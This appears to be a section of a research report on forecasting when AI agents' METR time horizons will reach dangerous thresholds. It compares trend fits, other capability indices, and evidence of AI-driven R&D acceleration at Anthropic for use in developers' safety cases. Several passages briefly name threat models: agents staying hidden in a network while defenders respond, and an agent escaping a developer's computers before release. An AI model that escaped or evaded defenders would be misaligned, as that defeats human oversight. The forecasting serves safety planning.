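A level error that makes agents look too capable gives a developer extra time, but only if it affects the dangerous act as well. In the running example, the suite gives a horizon of 10 hours, the danger begins at 160 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months. Here is how long the developer has under different assumptions about the gap:

| Agents' real ability at the dangerous act | Time until 160 hours |
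|---|---|
| Same as on the suite | 16 months |
| Horizon 16 times shorter, same growth | 32 months |
| Horizon 16 times shorter, doubling every 5 months | 40 months |
| Horizon 4 times longer, same growth | 8 months |

If the gap comes only from measuring in different people's hours, the developer gains no time. Suppose insiders work 16 times as fast as newcomers. An agent with a 10-hour horizon in newcomers' hours then has a horizon of about 38 minutes in insiders' hours. The dangerous task takes newcomers 160 hours and insiders 10, so the agent needs four doublings to reach it on either measure. Anyone who converts the horizon to insiders' hours but leaves the threshold at 160 will wrongly conclude that the danger is 32 months away.

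The reliability of a safety forecast also depends on how closely the danger resembles a benchmark task. Breaking into a computer gives clear feedback, and agents do well on long tasks of that kind. Staying hidden in a network while its defenders respond is closer to messy real-world work. To automate AI research, an agent would need the judgment that METR's evaluation-design task requires.

A developer that ignores a real 16-fold gap will have safeguards and restrictions in place 16 months before they are necessary, but one that relies on a gap that doesn't exist will have no safeguards for the first 16 months of the danger. The second mistake can be irreversible, so a developer should claim the extra time in a safety case only if it has tested agents on the messy parts of the dangerous act itself, with as much human help as an attacker could provide.

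## Fitting the trend over release dates

A doubling time comes from fitting a straight line to the horizons of successive models, and it depends heavily on which models are included. METR's line for models released since 2024 rises more than twice as fast as its line for models released since 2019, although both end with the same models. A straight line may also be the wrong shape. Other curves fit the past data about equally well and lead to very different forecasts.

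### The regression

METR uses only models that set a record when they came out, because the forecast is about the best available agents. It fits the line

log₂ h = a + b × d

where h is a model's 50% horizon and d is its release date in years. The slope b is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 1 ÷ b years. METR chooses a and b by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the points and the line. The gaps are in doublings, so a horizon twice as long as the line predicts counts the same whether it is four seconds or four hours.

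The fit treats every horizon as exact. A model affects the slope more the further its release date is from the average, so the oldest and newest models matter most, and METR measures the newest ones least precisely. METR limits this problem by leaving out horizons above 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of the software market, uses the same cutoff in its refit of METR's data.

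Fitting the trend only to record-setting models adds a small bias, because a model with a lucky result is more likely to set a record and be included. This makes the line slightly too high, and also too steep if luck matters more near the suite's ceiling.

METR counts only 11 record-setting models on TH1.1, down from 17 on TH1. The trend line still fits very closely. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reports that METR's original fit had an R² of 0.98, meaning the line accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

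A high R² is weak evidence of a steady trend, because a series of records can only rise, and a line fitted to almost any steep rise has a high R². Suppose eight record-setting models come out a year apart, and the horizon doubles every 7 months for the first five years and every 3.5 months for the last two. A straight line fitted to the log horizon has a doubling time of 5.7 months and an R² of 0.97. The R² is still high even though the pace of progress has doubled, and a forecaster using this line will expect the next doubling to take over 60% longer than it would at the recent pace.

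### The effect of the starting year

On TH1.1, the doubling time falls as the starting year gets later:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 10 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 26 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 17 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 12 months |

METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, or 11-fold to 5-fold growth per year. METR gives no interval for the trend since 2024. Malo and colleagues got nearly the same result for models since 2023, 129 days with an interval of 102 to 154. METR's interval reflects uncertainty about the tasks, while Malo and colleagues got theirs by resampling the models.

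Neither interval accounts for the choice of starting year, which can matter more than either source of uncertainty. Malo and colleagues extended the trend since 2023 and projected that agents' time horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) around September 2027, with a range from April 2027 to February 2028. The trend since 2019 gave November 2028, nine months after the end of that range.

The earliest models are weak evidence of the current pace. GPT-2's horizon depends on single-step tasks that have little in common with hours of debugging, so the fall in doubling time from 196 to 131 days could partly reflect a change in the kind of task. But the best models since 2023 have had horizons of minutes or hours, so tasks that take seconds cannot explain the further fall from 131 to 89 days.

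### The pause before the jump

The horizons of individual models suggest a better explanation:

| From | To | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), 3.5 minutes | GPT-4o (May 2024), 5 minutes | 0.5 | 27 months |
| GPT-4o, 5 minutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 60 minutes | 3.6 | 2.6 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 minutes | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), 320 minutes | 2.4 | 3.7 months |
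| Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), about 40 hours | 2.9 | 3.2 months |

The horizon barely grew for 14 months after GPT-4. It then grew twelvefold in nine months and has since doubled every three to four months. The old suite also shows this slow growth after GPT-4, with horizons of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o.

The fit that starts in 2023 includes the pause, while the one that starts in 2024 begins near the end of the pause and includes all of the jump. Neither gives a good estimate of the pace since the jump. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon doubled about every 3.4 months. Because this estimate compares two models on different suites, the true doubling time could easily be a few weeks longer or shorter.

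The jump coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. The jump also crossed the flat range from 2 to 30 minutes, but Fithian and Nguyen's ability scores rose along with METR's horizons. It is therefore more likely that the pace of progress changed than that the tasks produced the jump, at least over the period as a whole.

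### Choosing a break after seeing the data

An analyst who sees a bend in the chart and starts a new trend line there will tend to exaggerate the change in slope. Suppose that progress is steady, with a doubling every four months, but one model scores half its true horizon by chance. A line that starts at this model shows four doublings over the next year instead of three, which implies a doubling time of three months. The analyst is most likely to start at this model because its low score creates the visible bend.

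Testing the bend for statistical significance doesn't remove this bias if the analyst has tried several dates. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

The best check on a break in the trend is to set its date first and then wait for new models. METR had already fitted a separate, faster trend to models from 2024 and 2025 in its March 2025 announcement, so the models released since then are a fair test. Malo and colleagues fitted a trend only to record-setting models from before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent Claude Code. All eight later record-setters in their data had longer horizons than this trend predicted, and the median was 3.6 times the prediction. They chose the date because of a product launch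 rather than a bend in the chart, which reduces the risk of picking a convenient low point. However, the eight results are not independent, because a task suite with unusually easy hour-long tasks would raise all eight horizons.

Cotra's forecast was also too low. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median estimate to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 by September.

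Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's horizon over a little more than nine months gives a predicted horizon for Astra of 14 hours at the rate since 2019, 24 hours at the rate since 2023 and 49 hours at the rate since 2024. Astra's reported 40 hours is closest to the prediction from the rate since 2024. If TH2 produces horizons 55% longer than TH1.1 would, the comparable figure is 26 hours, which fits the rate since 2023 instead. In either case, the rate since 2019 is much too slow, and a safety case that relies on it is likely to overstate the time left.

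### An S-curve with its turning point in the past

Exponential growth cannot continue forever, and Ge and colleagues argue that METR's data fit a slowdown just as well. They fitted an S-curve (also called a sigmoid), which starts out exponential, grows most quickly at its turning point, and then levels off:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here σ is the logistic function from METR's success curve, γ is the horizon at which growth ends, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the speed and timing. Ge and colleagues' best fit to 15 record-setting models put the turning point at June 6, 2025, eight months before they published. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. They concluded that a plateau might be near but also considered continued exponential growth plausible.

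Most of the difference in error comes from how each group measured it. Ge and colleagues squared the gaps in minutes, while METR fitted its line by minimising the gaps in doublings. If a curve gives GPT-4 twice its recorded 5.4 minutes, the squared error is 29, but if it gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model in their data, twice its 173 minutes, the squared error is about 30,000. The S-curve therefore had to match the last few models closely, while even large relative misses on the earlier ones barely affected the error. An error of 27 means a typical miss of about five minutes, which is tiny for the newest model but 150 times GPT-2's horizon.

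Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing curves fitted in different ways isn't fair, and that they tested the S-curve only on the data they used to fit it. The S-curve has three adjustable numbers and METR's line has two, which gives the S-curve a further advantage on that data.

Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve, and its turning point was far in the future. The two results differ because the curves were fitted on different scales. On a logarithmic scale, an S-curve can only bend downwards, because its percentage growth slows from the start. METR's series bends upwards in 2024, so the S-curve that best fits all the models on that scale is almost straight, which puts its turning point far in the future. Measured in minutes, the growth from one to three hours during 2025 looks like a straight line, and the middle of an S-curve fits that well.

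Later models have ruled out this particular S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its turning point. The horizons on either side of this curve's turning point, June 6, 2025, were 94 minutes for o3 and 138 minutes for GPT-5, so the curve should level off at just under four hours. Opus 4.5 came out five days after the newest model in the data, and METR put its horizon at 4.8 hours on the same suite. The interval for Opus 4.5 is wide, so that estimate alone would prove little, but even the lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, about five hours, is above the curve's ceiling.

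### Two technologies instead of one

Ge and colleagues also propose a model in which the horizon is the product of a base model's ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. If one levels off while the other improves quickly, the product can keep growing, so a series of separate breakthroughs can look like one exponential trend. They estimate that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Without another breakthrough, the horizon would then level off.

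This model accounts for the pause after GPT-4 and the jump in 2024 better than a single curve does. However, its forecast stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026 and then falls below it, while horizons in early 2026 were already well above that trend. The gains from reasoning also show no clear sign of running out, since the doubling time was 3.7 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 and 3.2 months from Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra.

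Their broader point still holds, because the data cannot exclude a later plateau. At its turning point, an S-curve is only a factor of two below the exponential it first followed. METR's estimates are often uncertain by that much in each direction, so the slowdown would be hard to see at that stage. Two doubling times later, the gap is a factor of five. If horizons double every four months, evaluators might therefore need most of a year after the turning point to be confident that growth was levelling off.

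### Faster than exponential

Growth could also speed up continuously, for example because better AI makes AI research faster. Ge and colleagues report that METR compared its exponential line with a hyperbolic curve, which rises to infinity at a fixed date, and found that the exponential fitted substantially better. In a milder version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which also leads to infinity in theory. If the next doubling takes 4 months, all the later ones together take only 36 more months. Real progress would have to fall below such a curve before then, but it could follow the curve for years.

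Because growth sped up in 2024, any upward-bending curve appears to fit the whole series well, but a single increase in the growth rate followed by steady growth fits at least as well. To distinguish the two, we need to know whether the doubling time has kept getting shorter since that increase.

The time horizon doubled 5.3 times in the 18.3 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra. At a steady pace, the first 2.4 doublings, up to Opus 4.5, should have taken 8.3 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, they should have taken 9.6 months. They took 9.0 months, almost exactly halfway between the two predictions. Changing Opus 4.5's horizon by 10% would shift the steady-pace prediction by about two weeks, and the confidence interval for that horizon is far wider than 10%. The horizons therefore cannot show whether growth has been steady or accelerating since early 2025.

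### How far the shapes diverge

Even with more elaborate statistics, four trajectories fit METR's results up to December 2025 about equally well: a straight line on the logarithmic scale, two curves that bend upwards, and one that levels off. All four predict whether an agent passes a task with the same average squared error, 0.067. This is a weak test of the trajectory's shape, though, because each fit also lets individual models deviate from the trajectory. A model's predicted results then depend mainly on its own ability and only slightly on the trajectory.

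The running example shows how much the choice can matter. All three curves below give a horizon of 10 hours now and a current doubling time of about four months:

| Shape | 12 months ago | In 24 months | Reaches 160 hours | Reaches 2,560 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 1.8 hours | 4,150 hours | In 14 months | In 23 months |
| Steady exponential growth | 1.3 hours | 640 hours | In 16 months | In 32 months |
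| S-curve that levels off at 80 hours | 1.0 hours | 75 hours | Never | Never |

The highest and lowest curves differ by a factor of 1.7 for one year ago, which is within the usual uncertainty of a single horizon estimate, and by a factor of 55 for two years from now.

A danger that begins at 160 hours would arrive only about two months sooner under accelerating growth than under steady growth. A developer that needs 12 months to build safeguards would still finish in time. At 2,560 hours the difference is nine months, so the shape of the curve matters more as the threshold gets further away. The possibility of a plateau doesn't help a safety case much at either threshold, because no one can tell from the data beforehand whether the plateau will come, and a developer that wrongly plans for one will have no safeguards when the danger arrives.

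### Release dates and unreleased models

METR's trend uses models' public release dates. METR measures only public models, sometimes long after their release, and it skips some releases. Developers can use a model internally for months before releasing it and may never release some models.

If the delay before release is constant, it causes a level error. With a four-month delay and a four-month doubling time, developers' internal models always have twice the horizon of the best public model. A growing delay causes a trend error. Suppose internal horizons double every four months, but the delay grows from two months to six over six doublings. Those doublings take 24 months inside the company and 28 months in public, so the public doubling time is about 4.7 months.

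From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, including results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure comes from an index of benchmark scores, so it cannot be converted directly into a doubling time for time horizons.

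According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), the data included three internal models that were better than any public one. thezvi (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could look like a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. That conclusion is too strong, because adding newer unreleased models raised Anthropic's earlier estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

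According to Infobae, METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. Still, the three internal models are direct evidence that the best public model can be well behind the best existing one.

How much this matters depends on where the danger would arise. A criminal outside the company usually has to wait for a release, or for a stolen or open-weight copy. An agent can escape from a developer's own computers before anyone outside has heard of it. If the best public horizon is 10 hours and the trend reaches 160 hours in 16 months, a developer whose internal models are four months ahead would reach 160 hours in 12 months. If its safeguards take 12 months to prepare, it would have to start immediately.

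## Agreement with other measures of progress

A doubling time measured on METR's tasks could reflect something peculiar to those tasks, so the best check is a measure that someone else built from different tests. The most useful is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which began rising faster at about the same time as METR's time horizons did. There is less agreement about what has happened since late 2025.

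### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines benchmark scores into the index using item-response theory, with a formula that closely resembles METR's success curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates these values together, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks.

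METR's curve uses log h where Epoch's uses C, and the logarithm of human time where Epoch's uses D. The important difference is that Epoch infers difficulty from the models' results, so it needs no human times.

ECI points have no meaning by themselves, but a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch has estimated growth since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, which would be about one doubling every four months. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the index's pace roughly doubled in early 2024, so the earlier pace would have been about one doubling every eight months. METR's own estimates of the doubling time are 4.3 months for models since 2023 and about seven months in its original paper.

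This agreement is partly built in, because the rate of 5 points per doubling came from comparing the index with METR's horizons, so the two had to show the same average pace up to the index's launch. The acceleration of both in 2024 is better evidence, because a quirk in METR's tasks would not have made the index accelerate too.

Later models provide a fairer test of the pace. Epoch estimates that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, which would be about 11 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That is 2.2 doublings and implies a horizon of 24 hours for Astra, compared with the reported 40. If TH2 produces horizons 55% longer than TH1.1, as in the earlier example, Astra's 40 hours would be 26 on TH1.1, close to the 24 implied by the index.

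### How independent the measures are

The index doesn't use human completion times, so errors in those times can't explain why it and METR's time horizons accelerated together. The two measures also use different tests and scoring rules, which makes a shared quirk of task selection a less likely explanation.

But both measures track the same models, and both rely mostly on the kind of checkable task that developers train on most. Their agreement therefore supports METR's trend for benchmark tasks, but it is much weaker evidence that the trend holds for doing research or staying hidden.

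Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that three of the four measures it tested had accelerated, which it attributes to reasoning models. It fitted several curves to each measure and checked which best predicted results left out of the fitting. These findings make it unlikely that the bend in METR's chart is due to chance.

Two measures can also show similar growth rates but different horizon lengths. Horizons calculated from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, doubled about every five months, but in early 2026 they were almost four times as long as METR's.

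The November 2026 evaluations by Kinniment and colleagues include METR's own index, MCI, and describe its modelling method in an appendix. If MCI uses the same agent runs as the time horizon, agreement between the two would be a check on the human completion times and the success curve, but not on the choice of tasks.

### Predicting a horizon from other scores

If the measures track the same ability, other benchmark scores should predict a model's horizon before METR measures it. Aigazine reports that Epoch's predictions from ECI had an R² of 0.92 against METR's results. For Opus 4.5, Epoch predicted 2.6 hours, and METR measured 4 hours 49 minutes on TH1. An error of nearly a factor of two is compatible with a high R² because the horizons span a wide range. This error corresponds to less than four months of progress, which is tolerable for a long-term forecast but too large to determine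 which of two new models is stronger.

Predictions of METR's time horizon from other benchmarks can be unstable, as a February 2026 forecast shows. The forecaster added four newer benchmarks to Epoch's method, for a total of ten, and fitted the logarithm of METR's horizon to the resulting scores of eight models. The fit put Claude Opus 4.6 far ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex, mainly because Opus 4.6 scored highly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The forecaster distrusted this lead because developers tend to publish their most flattering scores, and guessed horizons of about 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex.

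Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores. Adding it to the fit lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro, because the method estimates difficulty from all the models together. The new fit put Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model had changed, and gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the longest horizon, at 11 hours. METR later estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but the interval is so wide that the estimate is a weak test of any prediction.

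Anthropic also calculates its own version of the index, called AECI, which adds internal benchmarks. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, abstatisticalconsulting read the AECI values off a published chart and found that they matched the logarithm of METR's 50% horizons with an R² above 0.99. The fit predicted a 50% horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7. But for Opus 4.8, Anthropic calculated the index from 11 evaluations instead of 25. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the same writer found that all the values on the chart had shifted slightly, so the conversion to hours had to change too. Outsiders can't check how much of such a shift comes from the choice of internal tests.

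More recent evidence suggests that the measures agree. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used AECI to estimate that the strongest available models could complete 30-to-40-hour tasks. This is close to the time horizon of one working week reported from METR's November evaluations.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

AECI is also the basis for the strongest claim of a recent acceleration, METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, followed 11 weeks of work at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks,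 computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

The three unreleased models in the data finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Overall, METR judged the speed-up to be a factor of about two, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

The estimate of 1.9 has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but it varies more than that with the choice of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

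Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. A company that starts six months behind the frontier and catches up a year later has made 18 months of progress in 12, a speed-up of 1.5, even if the frontier moved at its usual pace. Catching up can't explain internal models that are better than any public one, but it is a good reason not to apply Anthropic's 1.9 speed-up to the whole industry.

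Other measures suggest a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that frontier progress has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of ECI, compared with Epoch's figure of 14 since late 2024.

| Measure | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times |
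| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI's version of ECI, compared with Epoch's | 1.2 times |
| METR's time horizon, after and before Opus 4.5 | 1.2 times |

These ratios are only roughly comparable because the periods and methods differ. The last one compares doubling times of 3.2 and 3.7 months, and a different task suite at the end could explain the whole difference. Together, the ratios make some acceleration since late 2025 likely, but a doubling of the pace across the industry is much less certain.

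### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration comes from using AI in research. If the contributions are additive, a pace of 1.9 consists of the old pace of 1, plus about 0.7 from AI and 0.2 from everything else. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025.

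The 80% figure is much less certain than the speed-up itself. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed.

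Outsiders can't resolve this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

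thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public report. That may be true, but METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It is reasonable to give METR's judgment some weight, but not to treat the missing evidence as if it had confirmed that judgment.

### When the pace changes for a known reason

If progress speeds up for unknown reasons, data from earlier years are still useful for estimating the trend, because the faster period may be due to chance. But if AI assistance is known to have raised the pace and will remain available, data from the years without it reflect conditions that no longer exist, and including them makes the estimated trend too slow.

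In the running example, the wait is 16 months with a four-month doubling time. If that doubling time comes from before the change and horizons speed up as much as the index, the wait falls to about 11 months at 1.4 times the old pace and about 8 months at 1.9 times. A developer who needs 12 months for its safeguards would be too late in both cases. But a forecaster who already uses the doubling time since late 2025 would count the speed-up twice by applying it again, because the recent horizons include it.

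The cause also affects how long the new pace should last. Catching up ends when a company reaches the frontier, and spending can't indefinitely grow faster than revenue and investment allow. But AI assistance could keep increasing the pace as models improve, in which case even a trend line fitted only to recent models would underestimate future progress. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

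A developer that waits for an acceleration to appear in the trend will learn of it late. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### The expenditure horizon

Agents look less capable when measured on how well they do research without help. METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent is the better value only below that budget.

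For example, suppose a person needs $2,500 for each 1% improvement, while an agent achieves a 1.2% improvement with its first $1,000 and none after that. The person needs $3,000 to reach 1.2%, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. With $10,000, the person would reach 4% and the agent would remain at 1.2%.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Answers from two experienced contributors implied about 16 hours of work per 1% speed-up, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then ran agents six times from a highly optimised record of about 86 seconds, spending around $10,000 per run.

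The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the best models' changes good enough to use, though most were small adjustments to settings.

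At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work, so the result doesn't clearly contradict time horizons of a day or so. METR calls this conversion awkward because most of the cost came from experiments rather than the agents. The gains stop, however, and $3,300 is just over 1% of the estimated $250,000 of work people have put into the contest. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, in which case running the same agent again mostly turns up what it has already found.

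The dollar figure for human progress is rough. If the true cost is $5,000 per 1%, the best agent's horizon roughly doubles, although its speed-up is still about 1.5%. METR doesn't know whether developers trained their models on this contest, which would make the agents look better than they are at new research. Because the tests covered only one problem and didn't include the newest models, they give no doubling time to compare with METR's main trend.

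The NanoGPT result is compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, where researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant. An agent that soon runs out of ideas can still save a researcher a lot of time by carrying out the researcher's ideas. If agents stop falling behind at large budgets, the two curves will no longer cross and there will be no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions, including those in many developers' safety policies.

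## From the trend to the date of a dangerous capability

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster needs the present horizon h, the doubling time D, and the threshold H, which is the horizon at which the danger begins. The waiting time is

T = D × log₂(H ÷ h)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. Test results give imperfect estimates of h and D but no estimate of H, which is the least certain of the three.

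### What each error costs

If the horizon is wrong by a factor of f, the forecast date shifts by D × log₂ f, where D is the doubling time, no matter how many doublings remain. An error in the doubling time shifts the date more when more doublings remain. A twofold error in the horizon shifts the date by one doubling time, and an error in the doubling time of about 14% does the same with seven doublings to go, or 50% with two to go.

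The steadiness of the trend was a good defence of the forecast in 2025, but it is a weaker one now because models are closer to the threshold. If the threshold is 167 hours, a working month, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 7.4 doublings away in February 2025 with its one-hour horizon, while GPT-6 Astra, with a reported horizon of 40 hours, is only about two doublings away. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in the human times changes the doubling time by less than 10% but could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At Faisal's figure of 3.6 months per doubling, a 10% error in the doubling time now shifts the date by about three weeks, and a 2.3-fold error in the horizon shifts it by more than four months.

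METR's claim that a tenfold error in the measured horizons shifts the forecast date by about two years also needs updating, because it assumes seven months per doubling. At 89 days per doubling, the same error shifts the date by less than 10 months, but the wait has shrunk even more. If the measured horizons were ten times too short, GPT-6 Astra's true horizon would already be 400 hours, well past the threshold. If they were ten times too long, the wait from September 2026 would be 19 months instead of seven.

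Kwa and colleagues more cautiously expected that, even with a tenfold error, agents would in under a decade do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. The trend reaches that point well within that period. If o3's 110-minute horizon is cut to 11 minutes, reaching a working month takes 9.8 doublings, or less than six years at seven months each.

### The wait until a working month

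The table applies the formula to two models, using the doubling times that METR found for models released since 2024, 2023 and 2019. METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The rows for 20 and 80 hours assume that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, which has been typical of METR's estimates.

| Present horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196.5 days |
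|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos Preview: 16 hours** | 301 days | 443 days | 665 days |
| 8.5 hours | 382 days | 563 days | 844 days |
| 55 hours | 143 days | 210 days | 315 days |
| **GPT-6 Astra: about 40 hours** | 184 days | 270 days | 405 days |
| 20 hours | 272 days | 401 days | 602 days |
| 80 hours | 95 days | 139 days | 209 days |

The wait could range from under five months to well over two years, counting from Mythos Preview. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in early September 2026, the central estimates run from March to October 2027, and Faisal's doubling time gives mid-April 2027. Allowing for a factor of two either way widens the range to December 2026 through April 2028.

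The choice of trend line also matters less when the forecast starts from the newer horizon. The fastest and slowest doubling times give dates 364 days apart when starting from Mythos Preview's horizon, but 221 days apart when starting from GPT-6 Astra's, because fewer doublings remain.

These dates are much earlier than the original forecast. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They calculated the interval by randomly altering their data 10,000 times for each of several sources of error and measuring how far the date moved. They warned that it left out most of their uncertainty, which came from possible changes in the trend and doubts about real-world work. The trend did later change. Their alternative forecast, based only on models from 2024 and 2025, gave a 50% chance that the one-month horizon would arrive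 in late 2026 or 2027. They had little confidence in this forecast because it rested on seven models, but it now looks like the better one.

### Why a month

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for choosing 167 hours. First, Richard Ngo argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would exceed human performance at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Second, new employees finish settling in and begin to create value after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn an organisation's context as they do, and then do work that depends on it.

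Neither reason comes from studying a dangerous act. Ngo's argument concerns an AI that is good at every kind of month-long work, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a one-month horizon on software tasks is different. The comparison with new employees is also imprecise. The source they cite says that settling in can take from a few weeks to more than a year, although people often become useful about halfway through. Three weeks is about 115 working hours and a year is about 2,000, a difference of just over four doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, choosing a year instead of three weeks moves the date by almost 15 months, which is twice the time the trend would take to get from GPT-6 Astra's horizon to one working month.

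A month is a reasonable marker for when to worry. It is not an estimate of where any particular danger begins.

### What horizon automated research would need

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has tried to quantify one such capability. One of its milestones is an automated coder, an AI that could take over the programming at an AI company. According to Witkin, the group called METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". A forecaster who uses the trend to predict when this milestone will arrive has to decide how long a horizon an automated coder needs.

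In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his horizon requirement from three years to one year. A factor of three is 1.58 doublings, so this change alone brings the date forward by 141 days at a doubling time of 89 days, 208 days at 131 and 311 days at 196.5. Tripling every horizon METR had published would have had the same effect on his forecast.

Both requirements sound long for a programming job. One reason to set them so high is that they are measured in benchmark hours, and benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. If an automated coder must handle projects that take a month in practice, and benchmarks overstate agents' horizons by the factor of 33 that Naam calculated for OpenAI, its benchmark horizon has to reach about 5,500 hours, or 2.7 working years. If most of Naam's gap comes from whose hours are counted, and the real factor is three, a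 benchmark horizon of three months is enough.

The disagreement over the threshold therefore overlaps with the disagreement over real work. A forecaster who sets a three-year requirement to allow for messy work and also discounts the horizon for messiness counts the same gap twice.

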